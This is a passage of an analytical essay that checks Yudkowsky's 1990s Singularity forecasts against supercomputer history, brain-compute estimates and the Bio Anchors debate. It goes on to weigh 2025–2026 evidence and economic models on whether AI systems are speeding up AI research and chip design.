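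The 2025 book calls for governments to stop the development of more powerful AI through an international treaty, and to enforce the treaty by military action if necessary. Inspectors would monitor any collection of computers more powerful than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Yudkowsky had stopped using chips to predict superintelligence, but he now wanted governments to control them to prevent it. Chips are easier to find and count than ideas, but better programs need fewer chips, as he had argued in 2013, so a fixed limit would become less safe as methods improved. He and Soares therefore also want to ban publishing research on more efficient AI.

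## The forecasts compared with what computers did

Yudkowsky's early forecasts gave dates, and many of those dates have now passed. In an open letter of November 1996, he put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of the day at 10¹², with computer speed doubling every 18 months. From these figures he concluded that the Singularity, by which he meant computing power going to infinity, would occur in "approximately 2025". He told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years.

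### Where the dates came from

Computers needed 16.6 doublings to match the brain, which they would reach in late 2021. The doubling argument adds three years, which gives late 2024, or about 2025.

Other versions of "Staring Into the Singularity" gave other dates. In the one that Papworth copied in 2005, Yudkowsky tells readers to plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate for the brain, and says that "the numbers match in: 2021". This is probably the year when computers match brains, because the three inputs determine only that, and the 1996 inputs give the same year. Readers could easily mistake it for the date of the infinity because it comes just after the word "Singularity". Newer inputs would hardly have changed the year. When Yudkowsky published version 1.2.5 of the page in May 2001, IBM's largest machine had a nominal speed of about 10¹³, so computers needed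 another 13.3 doublings, or 20 years, to match brains.

The version that Hanson quoted in 1998, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, puts human-equivalent computers "at around 2035". Hanson left out the numbers behind that date, so we can only guess at them. The passage uses two-year doublings, which with the other 1996 inputs would move the date from 2021 to 2030. To reach 2035, the gap between computer and brain would also have to be five or six times wider. Alternatively, Yudkowsky may have meant ordinary computers rather than the world's fastest, since the passage goes on to compare the number of computers with the number of people.

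The table shows how much each input matters, starting from November 1996.

| Change to the 1996 inputs | Computers match the brain | Speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2021 | Late 2024 |
| Doubling every 12 months | Mid-2013 | Mid-2015 |
| Doubling every two years | Early 2030 | Early 2034 |
| Brain a thousand times slower | Late 2006 | Late 2009 |
| Brain a thousand times faster | Late 2036 | Late 2039 |
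| Desktop computer instead of a supercomputer | Early 2040 | Early 2043 |

A thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only 15 years, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the brain and still get roughly the right decade. The doubling time needs much more care, because an error in it recurs with every doubling. Changing it by six months moves the date by more than eight years.

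### Two ways to measure a brain

For his 1997 figure, Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ nerve cells with 5,000 connections each, and 100 signals a second along each connection, with about five bits of information per signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large groups of nerve cells often have to fire together to produce a signal distinguishable from noise, so a program might replace a thousand of them with something far simpler.

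Moravec based his estimate on the retina, which detects edges and movement before it passes signals to the rest of the brain. Robots' vision programs do similar work, and he estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The same approach had given 10¹³ in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. This method counts useful work rather than mere activity, but it assumes that thinking needs no more computation per gram of tissue than detecting edges. Bostrom thought the estimate was, if anything, too high, because evolution had probably made the retina's simple processing more efficient than the rest of the brain's.

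Bostrom started with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. Supercomputers would then match the brain between 2004 and 2008 by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, or between 2015 and 2024 by Bostrom's own. The 2015 and 2024 dates fit his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. He added that AI researchers might have to wait another ten years for machines that powerful, and that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

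In a 2005 postscript, he mentioned a project that was simulating nerve cells in much greater detail. He wrote that simulating a whole brain at that level would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Published estimates therefore differed by a factor of more than a million, or 30 years of Moore's law.

The spread comes mostly from disagreement about what to count. If each of Bostrom's four inputs were wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors would typically combine to a factor of about four, which would shift the forecast by only three years. Better measurements of nerve cells would hardly have helped someone who didn't know whether a computer must copy every signal or reproduce only the useful result.

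Vinge had drawn a more cautious conclusion from hardware as powerful as the brain. *The Coming Technological Singularity* says it is "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence before such hardware exists, which makes the hardware necessary but not sufficient. In his letter, Yudkowsky calculates when computers will perform as many operations as a brain, then starts the three-year countdown from that date, as if they could also do a researcher's job by then.

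### What the hardware did

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large set of equations. Yudkowsky's starting figure was good, since Intel's ASCI Red first reached 10¹² operations per second in December 1996, a month after his letter. The American machine Summit became the first on the list to pass 10¹⁷ in June 2018. A Chinese machine had come close in 2016, scoring 9.3 × 10¹⁶ on the test, though its theoretical maximum was above 10¹⁷.

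| Forecast | Brain estimate | Predicted date for a supercomputer | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010 | 2002 |
| Bostrom, 1997, using Moravec's newer estimate | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1997, counting signals | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 10¹⁷ | Late 2021 | 2018 |

These are impressive forecasts. Supercomputers took 21 and a half years to achieve the increase in speed for which Yudkowsky had allowed 25, doubling in speed about every 15 months. Bostrom was also right that the industry would find a way past the limits he saw approaching in about 2007. Growth then slowed to a doubling every 20 months, and by November 2024 the leading machine, El Capitan, was about 14 times as fast as Summit had been.

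Most of the gain before 2018 came from doing more things at once. Summit was about 115,000 times as fast as ASCI Red. It had roughly five times as many processor chips, and its main chips ran through their steps about eight times as fast. The remaining factor, nearly 3,000, came from chips that performed many more operations at each step. Measured by its total output, a leading supercomputer chip of 2023 was about 300,000 times as fast as one of ASCI Red's, which is a doubling every 18 months or so. (The later chip is really a package of several pieces of silicon and uses far more power.)

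The brain is highly parallel and its cells are slow, so Bostrom expected many moderately fast processors to suit a brain-like program well. Parallel chips would be useless for a mind in which each thought had to wait for the one before. Yudkowsky's argument, however, depends on researchers thinking faster, and splitting the same mind among more processors speeds it up only until the processors spend most of their time waiting for one another.

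Some of the growth also came from higher spending. According to Bostrom, the American government had ordered a machine that would perform 3 × 10¹² operations per second for 94 million dollars, or about 32,000 operations per second for each dollar. Summit cost about 200 million dollars and gave about 600 million operations per second for each dollar, so speed per dollar doubled about every 17 months between the two machines. El Capitan cost about 600 million dollars and gave about 2.9 billion operations per second for each dollar, so between Summit and El Capitan the doubling time was nearly three years. These are rough contract prices, not adjusted for inflation, but the slowdown is too large for that to explain.

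Spending matters even more for the computers that train AI systems. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 of them in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that the speed of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, while the cost of the hardware grew 1.9-fold. Speed per dollar therefore grew only about 1.3-fold a year, and larger budgets account for about 70 per cent of the growth in speed on a logarithmic scale.

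In March 2025 the largest machine in their data, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and had cost about seven billion dollars. At the low precision that AI programs use, it could perform around 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is equivalent to about 2,000 human brains by Yudkowsky's estimate.

Forecasts for cheap computers depended more on prices. In the late 1990s Moravec expected affordable machines to reach his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card with about that speed for $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1997 dollars, not including the rest of the computer. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2023, which was too high by a factor of more than a hundred.

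### Hardware, research ability and runaway growth

The forecasts were good for hardware but much worse for what was supposed to follow. When Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second, no program could do a researcher's job. In the same month, OpenAI released its first GPT, a language model that needed extra training for each new task. AI systems still could not replace human researchers in late 2021, when Yudkowsky's countdown should have begun.

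In 2026 AI systems do part of the work of AI research, but people still direct it. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks forecasts for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In April 2026 the forecasters thought such an AI was still in the future. The three original forecasters had moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. Programming is only one part of research, so even a superhuman coder might not meet the condition in Yudkowsky's argument.

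Runaway growth has not happened either. On the 1996 numbers, computing speed should have doubled between late 2021 and early 2023, doubled again in the next nine months, and become infinite by the end of 2024. Instead, the doubling time of the fastest supercomputers grew longer. AI computers improved faster than that, but mainly because companies spent more money on them rather than through the feedback Yudkowsky described.

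Yudkowsky's date was wrong, but that does not refute his feedback argument, because he predicted that doubling times would shrink once machines could replace human researchers, which they cannot yet do. Three decades of data therefore test whether brain-sized hardware is enough to produce such machines, but provide little evidence about what would happen afterwards. Vinge's thirty-year deadline for the means to create superhuman intelligence has also passed, in 2023, but the latest date that would not have surprised him was 2030, which is still to come.

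Yudkowsky's 1998 claim about his own abilities is harder to score. He gave himself five years to build a superhuman AI if he had brain-equivalent hardware and a Manhattan Project, and at most one more year for the Singularity to follow. Starting from 2018, that would have meant a Singularity by 2024. His ten-year version, which needed only part of the Internet of 1998, would have meant one by 2009. He wrote that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996", and he once had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005".

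Yudkowsky never received resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so strictly speaking his claim remains untested. AI companies came close to testing its general idea. They have spent far more than the original project's two billion dollars (perhaps thirty billion in today's money) and used far more than one brain's worth of hardware. By 2024 they had produced very useful programs, but no superhuman scientist. They did not use Yudkowsky's design, which he later abandoned.

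Bostrom was more careful about probability. He said in 2008 that he had only outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its chance at less than 50 per cent. But he too was wrong about how software would develop. He guessed that neuroscientists might know enough by 2012 for programmers to imitate the brain's way of learning. He doubted backpropagation, a method that trains a network by tracing its errors back through the connections, because he thought it worked for a few thousand artificial nerve cells but scaled badly. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with billions of connections, and they rely little on a detailed understanding of the brain.

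### Why a brain-sized computer sets no date

By 2021 Yudkowsky had become a sharp critic of forecasts like his own. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on when the computing power people have catches up with the computing power they need. The power they have rises and is easy to graph, while the power they need falls as they learn more about how to build minds. Nobody knows how much is needed now or how fast that amount is falling, and the brain is evidence only of how much computing evolution needed for its own very different design.

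Yudkowsky compared such forecasts to predicting AI from power use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can use 20 watts. He thought people took comparisons of operations more seriously only because they knew less about how brains and computers use operations. He also criticized his own teenage forecasts on these grounds, and thought the right answer in 1999 would have been that nobody knew.

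He was criticising *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, not just to run one. Because nobody knew the amount, she averaged several guesses. One was the computing done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Her median date was around 2050.

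The best reply to Yudkowsky is the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Alexander points out that AI has improved since 2020 largely because companies built giant data centres. Researchers could measure better methods as a multiple of the computing available, as Cotra had assumed, and no entirely new approach made her calculation irrelevant. Her main error was expecting methods to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the rate was closer to 200 per cent. Including the growth in computing, the combined gain was 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. Putting the newer numbers into a later version of her model gives human-level AI in about 2030.

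Moravec had used similar evidence in the 1990s. Bostrom quotes his explanation that AI had stalled for decades because budgets shrank as fast as chips became cheaper. Researchers went from ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s, and their programs stayed at about a million instructions per second, which Moravec compared to an insect's brain. Once cheap machines became faster in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. The electricity comparison is therefore too strong, because more computing has repeatedly made AI programs more capable, while more watts alone don't make a computer more intelligent.

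*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* sides with Yudkowsky, arguing that AI sped up because systems began using computing differently, the change he had expected to upset the forecast. Newer systems do much more calculation while answering a question, which is called test-time compute. The essay estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computing to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier numbered GPT model had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. It also objects to averaging a sensible guess with absurd ones. More than 90 per cent of the evolutionary total comes from nematode worms, whose calculations have no obvious bearing on how much an AI needs.

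Test-time compute partly supports each side, because it is a change of method that Cotra didn't foresee but it works by using more computing. One commenter on the essay adds that it quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs everywhere. Alexander has the stronger argument on whether computing drives progress, but Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't tell us how much computing is enough. It also doesn't support a date based on the speed of one brain.

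The forecasts of the 1990s left out the computation needed for training. According to Astral Codex Ten, GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. A machine with Yudkowsky's 10¹⁷ operations per second could do this in under two weeks. For GPT-5 the essay cites an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵, which would take the same machine 16 years. So a computer that matches a brain's speed might also need a long period of training, like a human childhood, unless its owners buy a much larger one to shorten it. Yudkowsky could hardly have known this in 1996, when programmers still wrote most AI programs by hand and few needed much training.

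The agreement between 16 years of machine time and the length of a childhood is probably a coincidence. GPT-5 knows far more than any sixteen-year-old but lacks some abilities that most of them have, and a different estimate for the brain would give a different age. Errors in such estimates also matter much less than they used to. When available computing and the methods for using it improve by a combined factor of 10.7 a year, a thousandfold error in how much computing an AI needs moves the forecast date by less than three years. The same error would have moved Yudkowsky's date by 15 years. This holds only if more computing can produce a human-level researcher and spending keeps rising as it has.

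## Are AI systems now speeding up AI and chips?

AI systems can't yet replace human researchers, but at one AI company they now write most of the code and run many of the experiments. Outside researchers estimate that this company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The measured gains are mostly in software, while Yudkowsky's 1996 argument was about chips.

### Three feedback loops

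Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own improvement:

- In the software loop, AI systems find better ways to build and run AI on existing chips.
- In the chip technology loop, they design better chips.
- In the chip production loop, they help to make more chips, which includes building factories.

AI will probably automate the software loop first. This loop also has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model. Production will probably come last, and its delay is the time it takes to build a factory. If better software alone can't sustain a runaway, software and chip technology together might. If those two are still too weak, adding production might be enough.

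Yudkowsky's 1996 argument described the chip technology loop, in which faster chips speed up the researchers who design faster chips. In his scenario, the software stayed the same and the factories kept up without delay. Within three years, he had described the other two loops as well. His seed AI relied on the software loop, and the assembler that was to fill the atmosphere in a morning was an extreme form of the production loop.

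### AlphaEvolve and chip design

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a program that improves other programs by trial and error. A person supplies working code and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and the models then build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve therefore works only on problems where a computer can check the answer.

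In one case AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large multiplications in Gemini's training, which made that step 23 per cent faster. Training involves many other steps, so the total training time fell by only 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Gemini had still helped to shorten the training of its own successors, whereas EURISKO's changes to its own control code only caused bugs. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent.

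The contribution to chips was smaller still. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers put the change into a coming version of the TPU, the company's AI chip. According to DeepMind's paper, ordinary chip-design software also found the redundancy at a later stage. An older DeepMind program, AlphaChip, arranges the components on a chip. In 2024 DeepMind reported that AlphaChip had laid out parts of a recent TPU with 6.2 per cent less wiring than human designers needed, but outside researchers dispute how it compares with commercial layout software.

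These results are improvements to individual designs. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument requires the time between chip generations to keep shrinking, and none of the results measures whether it does.

### How Anthropic measures its own speed-up

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published several measurements of its own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave these in June 2026:

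| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80 per cent, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| How many times faster Claude made a small training program run | About 3, May 2025 | About 52, April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended programming tasks | 26 per cent, late 2025 | 76 per cent, May 2026 |
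| How often Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher took | 51 per cent, November 2025 model | 64 per cent, April 2026 model |

These figures all need caveats, most of which Anthropic supplied. It called the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the amount of code doesn't measure its quality. The 52-fold speed-up shows that Claude is clearly better at this task than a skilled person, who needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast. But the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the original program contained, and real training runs contain much less.

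The comparison of next steps covered 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. Anthropic then tried 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude can often spot a mistake a researcher is about to make, but it is not yet a better guide than a researcher who is doing well.

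Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and perfect supervision. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about 18,000 dollars of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

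In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Such estimates can be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools were much weaker than the ones of 2026, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey. It also warned that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

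In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal messages and other records, and graded the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

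Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on how Claude rates its own work. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly the company advances. If Claude began doing a quarter of the tasks but people took just as long to finish the rest, the index would rise without the company advancing much faster.

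*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents working interactively with the company's staff ran for six hours for every hour the staff worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees spent more time on tools for monitoring agents, and their attention became the bottleneck.

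The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August, according to an OpenAI chart that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. At that rate, a researcher would spend about 150,000 dollars over 250 working days. OpenAI probably wouldn't spend so much on useless agents, but the spending doesn't show how much they speed up research.

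### An outside estimate

The measure closest to Yudkowsky's argument is how quickly the models themselves improve. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet consider the pace doubled. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

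On 5 November METR published its own estimate, after its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewing staff and comparing test results for unreleased Anthropic models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

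METR attributed about 80 per cent of the gain to AI's help with research, and did not think faster growth in computing power explained it. By that estimate, AI's help raised the pace about 1.7-fold, mainly by assisting people, because AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. Some employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, so even at this company, overall progress sped up much less than individual work.

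The estimate could be too high or too low. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, which AI systems also learn most readily. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster. The released models alone would support the view that Mythos Preview brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but Mowshowitz notes that this view no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

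Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster too. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR's estimate is the best available because METR is independent, but it covers only one company over one year.

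### Returns on software research

Doubling the pace of progress leads to a runaway only if each improvement raises the pace again. Whether better software can do that on existing chips depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In a 2025 Forethought study, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI programs had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. For example, by 2017 image-recognition programs needed one-eighteenth of the computing that equally good programs had needed in 2012, so their efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. They found that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, so r was probably above 1.

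They were far from certain. In simulations that Davidson and Tom Houlden published in the same month, r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Suppose that machines do all the research, that twice as efficient software runs twice as many of them on the same chips, and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The range then covers very different futures:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months |
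|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 4,500 years |
| 1 | The same | 2½ years |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | About 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39 per cent shorter | About 7½ months |

At 1.2, the acceleration is real but gradual. A modest error in the estimate would turn it into a slowdown.

One likely error makes r look too high. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from the extra computing, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than the estimate implies. The estimate could also be too low, because efficiency is easier to measure than new abilities, and a program that does something no earlier program could do may not count as an improvement in efficiency.

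More efficient software also does little about work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that still need a human. The model assumes that the tasks complement one another, so a million extra AI programmers can't make up for a shortage of people to choose the experiments. The bottlenecks Wilmers and colleagues describe are of this kind, since running more agents would add to the unread output unless the agents also needed less checking.

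### Can more researchers replace more computing?

Software research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If careful thinking can replace experiments, a growing number of AI researchers could keep speeding up their work without more chips. Otherwise, they will spend more and more of their time waiting for computers.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure which is closer to the truth. They wrote research effort F as

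F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is computing for research, L is human or artificial labour, and γ is the weight of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs gives each worker σ per cent more of it. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one sets a limit. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

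As a numerical example, suppose that labour and computing have equal weight, and that a company's AI researchers multiply while its computers stay the same.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

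If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers could at most double research effort. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a runaway in software would then require ideas to get easier to find. They consider this implausible because, in that case, humans alone could already have produced a runaway.

They estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted computing in the ordinary way, and −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

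The same purchases can produce both answers. Suppose that wages stay the same, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and a company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much computing. If σ is calculated from computing per researcher, it is 2. Now suppose that the company's largest model also takes 100 times as much computing to train. Each researcher can run the same number of full-sized experiments as before, but each experiment costs ten times as much. The company has not replaced any of these experiments with labour, which is now relatively cheaper, so σ is 0 if it is calculated from experiments per researcher.

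Which count is right depends on whether small experiments can predict what happens in large models. They often can for changes like AlphaEvolve's faster multiplications, because timing a single step shows the speedup. But a new training method may work in a small model and fail in a large one. AI researchers could get better at predicting large results from small tests, which would let them do more with the same chips.

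The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of full-sized experiments a company can run, which is one of the two quantities the second method compares. But a later estimate of OpenAI's computing in 2024 attributes about 90 per cent to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The exact ratio of research to training computing would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

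Forethought's researchers think there are ways around the limit. Better methods have reduced the computing that experiments need in the past, and could do so again. They might also shorten the months it takes to train each new model, a delay similar to the wait at a chip factory. A developer has more control over this delay than a chip maker does, because it can choose a shorter training run and accept a smaller improvement. But if useful experiments must always be nearly as large as the best model, and the best model keeps growing, more efficient methods won't allow more experiments.

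### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, nine economists combined these pieces in one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating progress if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that would reach infinity in a finite time.

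Their main loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. An elasticity gives the strength of each link, meaning the percentage change in the result for a 1 per cent change in the cause. The loop sustains itself if the three strengths multiply to more than 1:

r × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

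To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. From past models, they estimate that a 10 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.6 points. To keep the pace from falling, those 0.6 points must add about 10 per cent to research effort, or roughly 15 per cent for each full point.

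Nobody has properly measured the third number, the gain in research effort from capability. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. The economists conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself.

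This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that all improvements in AI software together produce a tenfold gain each year, rather than a threefold one. If effort still triples, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point. The loop would then already sustain itself if the 9 per cent figure is right.

But 9 per cent is too high, because the survey asked about people's output, while research effort also includes computing, which AI doesn't make more plentiful. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point, which is below even the lower threshold. The 1.6-fold gain is close to the 1.7-fold gain that METR's figures imply,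 though the two cover different periods and the match may be a coincidence.

So the economists' conclusion about the present seems sound, but it may not hold for the next few years. They expect the gain from each point to rise as AI systems take over harder parts of research. The most recent points may also have brought a much larger gain than the average over all 16. METR's November estimate is higher than Anthropic's in September, which is consistent with a strengthening loop, but the two estimates used partly different models and have wide margins of error.

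Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be temporary. For example, if a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. AI systems might also improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, without improving as much at choosing research problems or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

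Some improvements in method may also work only on larger computers. In an extreme example from the paper's appendix, better algorithms stop helping once their level matches the size of the training computer. With a computer of size 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but improving them from 10 to 100 adds nothing. Past progress would look just as smooth in this case, because companies kept buying bigger computers.

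### Faster and slower forecasts

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Others expect such an acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's estimate that, once AI can do the research, one year would most likely bring three years' worth of progress, and possibly as much as ten years' worth. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

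Mowshowitz goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation treats a single year's change as a trend. It also assumes that the remaining human work will be as easy to hand over as the work AI has already taken on, although people still choose the problems partly because AI is worse at choosing them. He also sees no clear bottlenecks in METR's report, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so readers can't judge how thorough it was.

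Forecasters who expected little change have done badly so far. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that combined growth in computing and software efficiency would triple in pace by 2029, and a group of successful general forecasters gave 8 per cent. METR's estimate makes those low probabilities harder to defend, although it is not a tripling and it measures test scores rather than computing and software efficiency.

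Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors* and now works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own assessment within weeks.

### Electricity, memory and factories

Software can improve for a while without new chips, but AI companies haven't tested how long, because their computing power has kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If experiments and training runs depend on that growth, a hardware shortage would slow the software loop too.

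Electricity is one possible limit. New data centres need power stations, grid connections and the consent of the people who live nearby. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, it led them to cancel projects worth $85 billion. Gas turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, said in late 2025 that it was sold out through 2028.

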